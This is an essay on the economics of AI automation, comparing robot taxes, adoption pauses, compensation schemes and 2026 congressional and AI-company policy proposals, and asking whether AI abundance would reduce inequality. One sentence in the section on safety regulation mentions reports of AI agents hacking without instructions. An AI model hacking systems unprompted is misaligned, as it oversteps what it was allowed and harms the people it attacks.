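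The government would like to support routine workers, but it sees only people's incomes, not their occupations. If it offers generous terms to everyone on a routine worker's income, a highly paid professional can work fewer hours, report the same income and collect the same support. A robot tax reduces this problem by narrowing the gap in hourly pay. In the simplest version of the model, while firms use both robots and people for routine work,

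routine wage = (1 + robot tax) × cost of a robot.

If a robot costs $40 for an hour's work and the robot tax is 5%, the routine wage is $42. A professional then has to work longer to earn a routine worker's income, so pretending to be one is less attractive and the government can be more generous to routine workers.

In the calibrated model, the best tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after that. It then falls to zero because everyone who chose a routine career before the policy began has retired. Younger people are treated less generously, which gives them a reason to train for something else. Rebelo and colleagues point out that a government would find this plan hard to keep to. In every later decade some routine workers will be unable to switch, and the government will be tempted to extend the tax to help them. If young people expect that, more of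 them will choose routine work.

Beraja and Zorzi's model doesn't fit the recent evidence on AI neatly. In the model, gradual automation protects mid-career workers, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found job losses among people aged 22 to 25. Some of these people can still change careers easily, but others have just spent years and taken on debt to train for an occupation exposed to AI, which makes them more like the workers in the model.

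### Harms that are uncertain and hard to undo

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, have a different reason for going slowly. A new technology grows faster than the old one and can spread to every sector, but it may turn out to be seriously harmful, through disinformation, mass unemployment or cyberattacks, for example. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to go back. As time passes without a disaster, people can be more confident that none is coming. A sector should adopt the technology once

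αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)N/(ρ − g_N)].

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the rate at which a hidden harm is discovered, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, δ is the damage per unit of the new technology's quality, and ρ is the discount rate. The right side is the risk of getting trapped, multiplied by everything a trapped sector would lose.

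In their illustration, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, any harm takes an average of 20 years to appear, and half of the sectors that adopt the technology cannot reverse the decision. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. The formula implies that with slower growth, the safest sector should wait about 18 years and the most dangerous about 43. With faster growth, the safest should wait only about 9 years, but the most dangerous should wait about 59 because the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities.

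Firms will adopt a technology too early if other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use in each sector by the expected harm to others, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Their numbers are illustrative, and they advise interpreting them cautiously.

The most doubtful assumption is that society learns about the danger by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines the alternative, that harm comes to light only through use, in a model with two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, has a 40% chance of being harmful and does damage of 3 per period if it is. Adopting it everywhere now loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But if harm appears, society can stop, and if it doesn't, the second period brings a gain of 1. Without discounting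 the second period, the average gain over both periods is 0.4, whereas society would learn nothing by waiting. If society could not stop, the same decision would lose 0.4 on average. Gans therefore agrees that irreversible uses call for more caution, but he would often speed up the adoption of reversible ones.

### Delaying use and delaying invention

All five models, including Gans's, are mainly about how fast firms use a technology, not how fast inventors improve it. People often confuse the two in public debate. Quartz's report on Acemoglu and Lensman's model is titled *The economic case for slowing down AI*, but it describes their conclusion as a preference for slower deployment. Gans calls the 2023 open letter a proposal for a pause on adoption, although it would have left businesses free to adopt GPT-4 as fast as they liked.

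Lehr and Restrepo compare the effects of a temporary tax with those of slower technological progress. They estimate that welfare would have been 0.42% lower if the technology behind routine-job automation had advanced 50% more slowly and no tax had been in force. They find a smaller loss, 0.05%, from slowing the improvements in Chinese industry that increased exports to the United States. In both cases, they find that a temporary tax would have raised welfare.

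A small automation tax deters firms from using AI systems that save little, whereas a pause on frontier AI can block systems that would save much more. Suppose a worker costs $100 and two AI systems can do the same task, one for $95 and the other for $60. A 7% tax raises the cost of the first to $101.65, so a firm choosing between it and the worker keeps the worker, and society gives up a saving of only $5. The second costs $64.20 with tax, so the firm still buys it, and the government collects $4.20 that it can give to the worker. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo likewise support an automation tax because the tasks that firms are only just willing to automate are so-so automation. Now suppose that only a new frontier model could do the task for $60. A pause would block that model, so the firm would use the $95 system instead. The worker would still lose the job, society would forgo a further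 $35 in savings, and the government would collect nothing.

A pause raises no tax revenue, which matters more in some models than in others. Lehr and Restrepo's model shares the revenue from an automation tax equally among all households. Beraja and Zorzi's model returns it to the firms, so the gain comes entirely from better timing of automation. A pause could in principle produce that kind of gain, but it would still forgo the cheapest and most useful automation along with the rest.

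A pause helps people more if only a future AI model could do their jobs. For them, it resembles the five years without machines in Lehr and Restrepo's economic model. But workers in the economic model know which jobs will be automated and can prepare. Few people can tell whether the next frontier AI model will threaten their job, so many would probably not prepare.

In that case, a complete halt postpones the shock without spreading it out. In the example with 100,000 jobs, suppose the jobs disappear over two years, after a two-year halt. This still causes 150,000 years of unemployment, and customers and shareholders lose $8 billion while they wait. Running the same change at half speed cuts unemployment to 50,000 years and their losses to $4 billion. On these grounds pacing is clearly better than a pause, provided that firms adopt each improvement soon after it appears. If they take a decade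 to adopt it, slower invention may do little to smooth the job losses.

Slower invention can still raise welfare in Lehr and Restrepo's model when the government does not tax the technology, especially if displaced workers lose a lot, move slowly to other work and face rapid change from the start. AI might meet those conditions better than the automation of routine jobs did, since that took more than twenty years. Beraja and Zorzi also found in numerical experiments that slowing automation brings larger gains when the wage gap opens faster. But once the best tax is in force, faster progress always raises welfare in Lehr and Restrepo's model, so a pause is at most a substitute for a tax that governments fail to impose.

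Acemoglu and Lensman's argument applies more easily to a pause, because in their model the damage grows with the technology's abilities. A pause would limit those abilities while people learned about the danger. But it would help only if evaluators could learn about the next generation of AI by studying the present one. If Gans is right that harms appear mainly in use, more time with today's models would reveal a lot about the harms they cause but perhaps little about those of later models.

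### Whether a pause is easier to enforce

To tax job-replacing AI, officials must be able to identify it. Automated checkouts are easy to identify, and Beraja and Zorzi mention that the Swiss canton of Geneva proposed taxing shops that install them. Beraja and Zorzi acknowledge that AI algorithms could be harder to classify. Two insurers may buy the same access to a model, one to help its clerks and the other to replace them. Taxing each sector according to its likely harm, as Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, requires even more information.

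Inspectors could monitor the few companies that train frontier models far more easily than every office that uses AI. This is the best practical argument for a pause over a tax, but a pause is easier to enforce because it ignores how people use the technology, so it would hold back both models that would help nurses and models that would replace clerks.

Governments also have simpler ways to slow adoption. Beraja and Zorzi say their results call for temporarily smaller subsidies for automation, not necessarily a net tax, and South Korea has already reduced its tax credit for investment in automation. A flat tax on all commercial AI services would be easier to collect than one that varies by use, because a few large providers make most of the sales. Like a pause, it would affect both helpful and harmful uses, but it would raise money and let the most valuable uses go ahead. It is unclear whether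 any government would pass such a tax.

### Paying displaced workers directly

Economists usually prefer to compensate people rather than interfere with the technology. Lehr and Restrepo find no reason to tax automation if the government can direct payments to displaced workers. In the example, eliminating the jobs over two years instead of ten gives customers and shareholders another $16 billion. They could use $9 billion of that to pay every unemployed worker's full wages and keep the remaining $7 billion.

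The five-year version still produces $3 billion more than the two-year version with compensation, because payments replace people's income but not the work they would have done. This advantage disappears if displaced workers accept lower wages and stay employed, as they do in Lehr and Restrepo's model. So the case for slower automation over direct payments is strongest when displaced workers would otherwise be out of work for long periods.

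In practice, it is hard to identify the workers who should receive help. The United States runs Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lose their jobs to imports, but Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that payments under the programme rose by less than one cent for every dollar of income workers lost to foreign competition. Determining whether someone lost a job because of AI would probably be even harder.

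Direct payments that helped displaced workers as much as the automation tax does would also be expensive. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the government would have to give each displaced worker about $19,000, or roughly $1.1 trillion in total. That is about 40 times the long-run cost of the import programme at its 2022 budget. The total is high partly because more than half of the workforce held routine jobs in 1980, and compensating a smaller group would cost less.

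Universal payments avoid the problem of deciding who qualifies. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* considers a government that sets taxes purely for the benefit of workers and can pay them a basic income. In this model, the government should in the long run tax capital more heavily than labour and give workers the difference, whatever the state of technology. But paying everyone leaves less money for people who lose their jobs. A clerk who has lost $60,000 a year gets the same amount as a colleague who has kept her job.

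## Whether slow or fast automation is more likely to be taxed and regulated

An automation tax or a payment to displaced workers can help only after a legislature passes it. The models that support gradual automation assume that governments adopt the best policy immediately, but real governments mostly act under pressure. It is disputed whether slow or fast job losses would put more pressure on them.

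### The argument that a sudden shock forces action

Most voters don't notice when a few thousand clerks lose their jobs each month, so no majority forms for new taxes or benefits. But if millions of people lose their jobs within a year, they and their families demand help, as do the shops and landlords that depend on their wages. The government can afford to help if AI has made the economy much richer by then.

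In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred argue that gradual displacement lets elites calm dissent with small concessions, while people who lose their jobs one at a time blame themselves for not keeping up. They think a rapid shock would give workers a common grievance, but they want that anger to produce a ban on advanced AI research, not a tax. They suggest that taxes on AI and a basic income could get in the way of a ban by making job losses easier to bear. A majority that wants action on AI may therefore not support taxing it. Sterri and Skjelbred also admit that sudden mass unemployment might bring authoritarians to power.

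Growth would not automatically pay for the help either. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) notes that the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital. If income shifts from workers to owners, the government collects a shrinking share of a growing economy unless it changes the tax system.

### The argument that reform needs time

People on the other side of the dispute point out that legislatures work slowly. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. In Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, says of his early career at internet companies, "I watched policy arrive years after the consequences did."

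Delay matters more if the people who want reform are getting weaker. Workers can strike only while employers need them. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs: Leverage without Labor*, expects that if AI took over all human work, welfare payments and democratic habits would continue for some time through inertia. But people support welfare partly because they can imagine needing it themselves, and a small class of owners who had never feared unemployment might gradually stop seeing a reason for it. By the time the damage was obvious, workers would have no leverage to repair it. Leicht cites American cuts to foreign aid as evidence that even small, effective payments are vulnerable when the recipients have no power.

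Leicht is writing about full automation, which he does not expect soon. If AI replaces only some workers, the others can still strike, and a shortage of nurses or electricians would strengthen their position. Everyone also keeps the vote, although he doubts that votes alone would be enough. His argument is as much about where automation ends as about how fast it goes, because slow automation would eventually remove the same leverage. But it would give workers more years to win something durable, such as ownership of capital. He would still rather reform institutions faster than slow down AI, though he accepts that slowing down would be better if AI moved fast enough.

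Fast automation would also give owners more money to spend on resisting a tax. Suppose a tax takes $100 billion a year from five companies and shares it among 250 million adults. Each company loses $20 billion and each adult gains $400, so the companies will hire lobbyists and hardly any of the adults will. The economist Mancur Olson described this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The imbalance exists at any speed of automation, but fast growth in profits would give the companies more to defend before lawmakers had agreed on a tax.

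### Slow help after the China shock

American manufacturing towns lost jobs to Chinese imports over many years. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labour markets whose industries faced more or less competition from Chinese goods between 1990 and 2007. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, annual household earnings fell by about $549 per working-age adult, and government transfers rose by about $58 per resident. There are roughly three residents for every two working-age adults, so transfers replaced about a sixth of the lost earnings.

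Most of the $58 came from general programmes, including medical, disability and retirement benefits. Trade Adjustment Assistance contributed only 23 cents.

A later study by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues estimated the total loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. That averages less than 200,000 a year in a workforce of about 150 million, so it was never a national emergency. The federal government's most forceful response was tariffs rather than compensation, and it came in 2018, more than 16 years after China joined the World Trade Organization. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck found that the tariffs did not bring jobs back to the protected industries but increased support for the Republican Party in the places they were meant to help.

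### Fast help in the pandemic

In 2020 the government moved much faster. President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13 and signed the CARES Act two weeks later, after the Senate passed it 96 to 0. The law sent most adults up to $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. Employers cut about 20 million jobs in April. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that 76% of workers eligible for regular unemployment benefits could receive more than they had earned.

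The speed caused problems. Congress chose a flat $600 partly because many states' computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's old wage. Anthropic notes that these systems were overwhelmed by the number of claims, that states took months to implement emergency extensions, and that billions of dollars went out in improper payments.

Congress also borrowed the money for this help instead of taxing the companies that did well out of the pandemic, and it even cut taxes for some business owners. The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that more than 80% of the 2020 benefit from one of these cuts would go to people with incomes above $1 million. The help was also temporary. Child poverty, by the Census Bureau's broader measure, was 5.2% in 2021, when families received an expanded tax credit and further cheques, and 12.4% in 2022, after these had ended.

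### What the two cases can and cannot show

The pandemic is evidence that a sudden shock produces generous payments, but not that it produces taxes or lasting redistribution. The China shock is evidence that losses that build slowly attract little help. It also counts against the argument for slowing automation to give governments time to prepare, because the US government had well over a decade to respond to the China shock and did little.

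The two cases differ in more than speed. The pandemic destroyed about ten times as many jobs in a month as Chinese imports did in twelve years, so the size of the loss could explain the response just as well as its speed could. Governments had also ordered many of the closures, nearly every business wanted help, and people expected to return to their old jobs. Workers replaced by AI may have no old jobs to return to, and their former employers may be doing well. Congress might be less willing to support these workers for ten years than it was to support laid-off workers for a few months during the pandemic.

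Gradual AI job losses might get more attention than the China shock did. The gains from Chinese imports were spread across millions of shoppers and thousands of firms, whereas a few AI companies are easy to identify and tax. Many people whose jobs are exposed to AI are also well educated and live in large cities, so politicians may hear from them sooner than they heard from furniture workers in small towns.

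Safety regulation has also been quick but weak. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reported in September that public concern about AI safety had grown after warnings from the industry and reports of AI agents hacking without instructions. Within days the White House had reached its voluntary accord with AI companies, but Congress has passed none of the binding bills.

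### What the AI companies propose

Anthropic's June 2026 proposals depend on how high unemployment gets. At about 5%, Anthropic wants to give every American a capital account, an investment fund that people could draw on for retraining or relocation. The federal government already provides such accounts for newborns, but they can hold only index funds. Anthropic would extend them first to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and would allow the accounts to hold shares in AI companies.

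It also proposes wage insurance, which covers part of the drop in pay when people have to take a worse-paid job. If the insurance covers half the gap, someone who moves from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one receives $10,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites American evidence that such a scheme can pay for itself, because people return to work sooner, claim less in benefits and pay more tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

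If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would support extending unemployment benefits automatically and binding every firm to rules that manage how fast it displaces workers. It discusses new taxes only for unemployment above historical peaks. These include higher taxes on capital gains and levies on AI use, measured by tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), computing power or revenue. Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for unemployment that high.

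Anthropic would start the capital accounts early, because they take years to grow, but would leave the largest taxes until a large share of workers had lost their bargaining power. If Leicht is right, this order is hard to defend. The company has promised to pay its fair share and committed $350 million to research and fellowships, but that spending is not a substitute for a tax.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April, includes shifting taxes towards capital and gains from AI, and creating a public wealth fund that gives every citizen a share. The company also suggests safety nets that expand automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the ideas "early and exploratory" and says it has received more than 400 responses.

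### What Congress has before it

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported in June that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Members of Congress have since introduced several ambitious bills of their own.

| Sponsors and month (2026) | Source of money | Use of money | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders, June | A one-time tax, paid in shares, that would give the government half of each large AI company | Dividends to the public, health care, education and housing | Sent to the Senate Finance Committee; no co-sponsors by late September |
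| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs, August | The larger of a 2% tax on the value of tokens and a 3% tax on AI revenue, with rates that rise with unemployment | Jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care | Sent to House committees |
| Kelly, September | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and AI companies' "excess profits" | Training, paid service jobs and unemployment benefits of at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks | Introduced without co-sponsors |

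The fund in Kelly's bill would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid later. In October, Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The bipartisan proposals are more modest. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes one that would improve federal tracking of AI layoffs and another that would give companies a tax credit of up to $2,500 per employee for AI training.

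President Trump has shown interest in public ownership too. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that he planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity in them, though no legal mechanism existed. He was still exploring the idea later that month, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026).

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. So far the record fits the claim that lawmakers do not pass taxes before an emergency. Lawmakers also need years to prepare, since they have not yet decided whether to tax tokens, profits, advertising or shares.

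The starting rates in the House bill are low. A 3% tax on all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue would raise about $3.2 billion a year at their third-quarter pace, enough to pay some 54,000 people $60,000 each. Representative Greg Casar also wants the tax to slow job losses. But if AI does a task for $95 that costs $100 with a worker, a 3% tax raises the AI's cost only to about $98, so the firm still replaces the worker.

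### Triggers that gradual losses would miss

If legislators tie taxes or benefits to unemployment in advance, they don't need to assemble a majority during an emergency. In March 2026, *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) relayed a report that Senator Brian Schatz was drafting a measure that would start an automatic government response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters. Such a law is easier to vote for because it costs little until it is triggered.

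Gradual job losses might never raise unemployment enough to trigger either measure. Suppose 4% of a labour force of 170 million is unemployed, AI eliminates 5 million jobs, and each person affected takes a year to find another. If all the jobs go within a year, unemployment rises to about 7%. If they go over five years, only a million of these people are out of work at any time, and the rate stays below 5%. The total time without work is the same, but the gradual losses would not raise the tax rate in the House bill or trigger Schatz's response. Anthropic suggests also watching wages, underemployment, the share of people in the labour force, and the labour share (the fraction of national income that goes to workers), which might capture some of what the unemployment rate misses.

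Ordinary unemployment insurance needs no trigger to help someone who has just lost a job. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends fixing it instead of creating programs for particular occupations, because forecasts of who will lose out are so unreliable. About a decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists, yet the profession is thriving. A subsidy for radiologists would have gone to people who didn't need it. But unemployment insurance does little for graduates who cannot find a first job, and young people have so far shown the clearest signs of harm from AI.

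### Attaching a tax to a slowdown

A slowdown would give lawmakers an unusual opportunity to tax the leading labs. The labs would need either an antitrust exemption or a law that also binds their rivals, and Congress could make a tax a condition of either. The tax would be fairly easy to collect, since AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, and inspectors enforcing the slowdown would already be checking the labs' computing power.

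The type of tax determines how much of the leaders' gain it takes. In the earlier example, a lab with revenue of $40 billion made a profit of $19 billion during a general freeze. A 50% tax on profits would take $9.5 billion, and a 3% tax on revenue only $1.2 billion. If followers caught up and prices halved, the lab would lose $1 billion. It would then owe no profits tax, but the revenue tax would add $0.6 billion to its loss. A profits tax therefore addresses the worry about entrenchment better, because it takes the most when the freeze has enriched the leaders and nothing when competition has removed their gains.

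Lawmakers would have to apply the profits tax whether or not there was a freeze. In the same example, if the 50% tax applied only during a freeze, a lab would keep $9.5 billion under a freeze but $10 billion if it won the race, so it would have reason to oppose the freeze. If the tax applied in both cases, the lab would keep only $5 billion from winning.

Taxing only the big labs would push customers towards open-weight models, which would help follower firms but leave much of the automation untaxed. Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that his bill would charge the company running an open-weight model if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This would close the gap in principle, but officials would have to determine why each company had adopted the model.

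Public ownership would give the government a share of the leading firms' gains long after a slowdown ended. But a government that owned half of OpenAI and Anthropic would lose money whenever an open-weight rival forced them to cut prices, which would make it harder for that government to write fair rules for their competitors.

### Why a pause alone buys only time

A pause raises no revenue, and firms could keep replacing people with existing models while it lasted. It would also postpone the larger shock and, with it, the pressure for reform, so lawmakers might do as little with the extra two years as the US government did during the China shock.

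How much a two-year pause would help depends on the reform. It could make a real difference to a state that needs to replace its benefits software. It would do little for capital accounts, since $1,000 invested at 5% a year grows to only about $1,100 in two years, compared with $2,400 in eighteen. Congress could pass a new tax during the pause, but it could also do so without one if enough members wanted the tax.

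Congress could give the labs more reason to support reforms such as a working benefits system or a profits tax by writing them into the same law as the pause, or by letting the pause end only when they were in place. If the pause depended on the reforms, the labs would have a reason to lobby for them, because they could not train their next models until the reforms were in place. But anyone who wanted the pause to last, including a company still catching up or a campaigner for a permanent ban, would have an equally good reason to block the reforms. A fixed end date avoids that problem, but lets the labs resume training even if Congress has done nothing for workers.

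## Whether abundance from advanced AI would reduce inequality

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that advanced AI would create enough wealth for even people without jobs to live well, and that delaying it would therefore prolong poverty. This argument is about living standards, not inequality, since a society can grow richer while income, assets and political influence become more concentrated.

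### What abundance could improve

| | What would count as an improvement | Whether growth alone could bring it |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | An hour's pay buys more | Yes, for things that machines can make in quantity |
| Absolute incomes | Poor households can afford more than before | Yes, if growth raises their wages, benefits or returns on savings |
| Income inequality | Low incomes rise relative to high ones | Only if low incomes grow faster |
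| Wealth inequality | People with few assets own a larger share of the total | Only if their assets grow faster than those of the rich |
| Inequality of power | People without wealth have more influence over laws and companies | Probably not |

Suppose a clerk makes $30,000 a year, an investor makes $300,000, and growth triples both incomes. The clerk is much better off, but the investor still makes ten times as much, and the gap between them has grown from $270,000 to $810,000.

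Cheaper goods would help wage earners, though less than it might seem. If a household spends a third of its income on rent and everything else halves in price, it can buy 50% more. If everything else became free, rent would still take a third of its income, and landlords might charge more because their tenants had money to spare. Lower prices also benefit investors, so they do little to narrow the gap between investors and wage earners.

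### The optimists' case

The boldest version of the argument comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive. They expect most people to prosper anyway, from investments, property and government payments. They estimate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They note that rich countries have raised social spending from less than 10% of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% now.

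Sam Altman made a similar argument in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and make goods cheaper. He proposed taxing large companies and privately held land at 2.5% of their value each year and sharing the proceeds among all adults. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed shifting taxes towards capital. Its proposal includes higher taxes on corporate income, according to Angelo (2026), and on top earners' capital gains, according to The Decoder.

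Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income". *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) counts him and Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, among the supporters of a universal basic income. Khosla has argued that AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030 (Fortune, 2026). Ten per cent of American output is now about $9,000 per person. If output grew tenfold, the same percentage would pay everyone $90,000.

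The arithmetic is sound, and with fast growth even a modest rate of redistribution could provide large sums. But in all these versions the money reaches people without jobs mainly through government, so the argument depends on laws that may not pass. It also assumes that tax revenue keeps up with output. Suppose a country gets 60% of its income from wages, which it taxes at 30%, and the rest from capital, which it taxes at 15%. It collects 24% of its income in tax. If output grew tenfold and all of it went to capital, the same rates would collect only 15%. Revenue would still be more than six times as large as before, provided that the owners of capital did not move it abroad.

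Mechanize also thinks that owning even a small amount of capital would probably pay for a comfortable retirement. A household with $20,000 in shares might now receive $400 a year in dividends. If output grew tenfold and capital's share of income rose from 40% to 100%, total income from capital would grow 25-fold. The household would then get $10,000 a year, but only if it kept its present share of the world's capital, which would mean reinvesting much of what it earned. Barnett and colleagues concede that people with almost no capital might live badly or even starve, though they consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies.

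### Taxing a larger income

Suppose national income is 100, of which workers get 60 and the owners of capital get 40. If advanced AI triples income to 300 but workers' share falls from 60% to 20%, workers still get 60 and owners get 240.

| | Today | With AI and no tax | With a 25% tax on capital income | With a 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Payments to workers from the tax | 0 | 0 | 60 | 120 |
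| Owners' income after tax | 40 | 240 | 180 | 120 |
| Workers' share of all income | 60% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

A 25% tax doubles what workers receive, but restoring their old share of income would take a 50% tax. The lower rate may therefore be enough for someone who cares about poverty, but someone who cares about relative inequality would want the higher one.

Without a tax, workers gain only if lower prices let them buy more with their 60. If the figures are already adjusted for the change in average prices, workers gain only if the prices of the things they buy have fallen relative to the average.

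The table's figures hold only if the tax does not shrink the economy. If the 25% tax reduced total income by 27% and the shares stayed the same, workers would get about 88 instead of 120, which is still more than the 60 they would get without the tax.

### Why the labour share might fall

Workers have received roughly 60% of income for a very long time, through successive waves of automation, so a fall to 20% would be a break with the past. Whether it happens depends mostly on how easily capital can replace labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms increase their capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. In a common model of production,

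capital income ÷ labour income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where K is the quantity of capital, L is the quantity of labour, and a is a constant that reflects the importance of capital. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so accumulating capital reduces its owners' share of income. If σ is above 1, it increases their share.

The next table starts from an income of 100, with 60 going to workers, and shows what happens when capital per worker grows tenfold.

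| σ | Total income | Paid to workers | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 156 | 146 | 94% |
| 1 | 251 | 151 | 60% |
| 2 | 348 | 112 | 32% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 460 | 60 | 13% |

The economy grows most when machines can replace people completely, but workers then gain nothing from the growth. When σ is 2, workers' pay almost doubles even though their share of income falls by nearly half.

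Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, use hammers to explain the low values of σ. A carpenter has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers become plentiful, each becomes less valuable and carpenters become more valuable. This has limited inequality in the past, because when the rich saved more, they pushed up wages and reduced the return on their own investments. Trammell and Patel therefore disagree with the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that σ has long been above 1. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy.

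Philip Trammell, who heads economic research at Epoch AI, and his co-author, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, think Piketty will probably be right about the future, though. A robot that needs no operator stays useful however many robots there already are. Trammell told Patel in a June 2026 interview that past automation is a poor test of this, because it never removed people from a whole supply chain. Even in American computers and electronics, he said, labour still accounts for about half of the value once suppliers are included.

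In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that the labour share of income would vanish only under an extreme condition. The return on capital would have to stay above the cost of wear plus the reward that savers demand, however much capital people accumulated. If machines lose 10% of their value each year and savers want 3%, each $100 machine must earn at least $13 a year. A shortage of land or energy could push earnings down to that level. Owners would then stop adding machines, and workers would keep some share of income. This is a good reason to doubt that the labour share would reach zero, but it could still fall a long way.

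### What could happen to wages

Wages can rise even as the labour share falls, as the table shows. But automation also has a displacement effect, which can push wages down.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as many small tasks that differ in complexity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can. As computing improves, machines can take on more complex tasks, which raises output but leaves more people competing for the remaining tasks. Owners respond by investing in more capital, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

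| Scenario | Assumption | Result for wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Some tasks always remain too complex to automate | They rise indefinitely, along with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise at first, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within five years | They collapse sooner, while output grows very fast |
| A burst of automation | Machines soon take over many tasks, but a long list remains | They collapse, then recover once investment has caught up |

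Output in the first scenario grows by about 2% a year, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a later summary of the model. In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse before machines have taken over every task. These simulation results depend on how many very complex tasks people do, which nobody has measured.

Pascual Restrepo, whose work with Nils Lehr supports a temporary automation tax, reaches a less gloomy result for wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all work but that computing power, though growing without limit, is finite at any moment. A firm will not pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work, so in the long run

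wage ≤ output from one unit of computing × units of computing needed to replace the worker.

If a unit of computing produces $0.50 of output and replacing an electrician for an hour takes 100 units, she can earn at most $50 an hour. That limit stays the same when the economy has ten times as many computers. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero because computing grows while the number of people does not. Restrepo's formula implies that workers get at most 20% of income once computers can do four times as much work as all workers combined.

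Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always withdraw from the AI economy and go back to producing and earning what they did before, so employers must offer them at least that much in total. Some workers could still lose while others gain. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if workers need a scarce resource that the AI economy also uses. For example, farmers who withdrew would still need land, and data centre operators might outbid them for it.

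This probably explains much of the difference from Korinek and Suh. In their model, workers need capital to be productive, and automation makes capital more expensive to rent. Restrepo's result is more reassuring, but it only puts a floor under total wages and does not give workers a share of later growth.

### Whether people would still pay for people

Customers may want some services because a person provides them. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, calls these services the relational sector in *What will be scarce?* and includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. He compares AI to the mechanisation of farming, which made food so cheap that Americans spent more of their income on other things. About 40% of Americans worked on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services just as cheap, people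 may spend more on human company and skill.

In an experiment that Imas describes, people offered 44% more for a human-made art print if only one copy existed. For an AI-made print, the premium was 21%. He infers that people see AI products as easy to copy. This is weak evidence about a whole economy, since few purchases resemble buying art. Imas thinks labour's share of income might fall, though not to zero.

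Trammell has worked out how even a mild taste for human work could keep the labour share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he supposes that a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people, but each extra machine-made good eventually adds very little. With one unit of human services, people spend 9% of their income on them when they also have one unit of machine-made goods, 52% when they have five, and 99% when they have ten.

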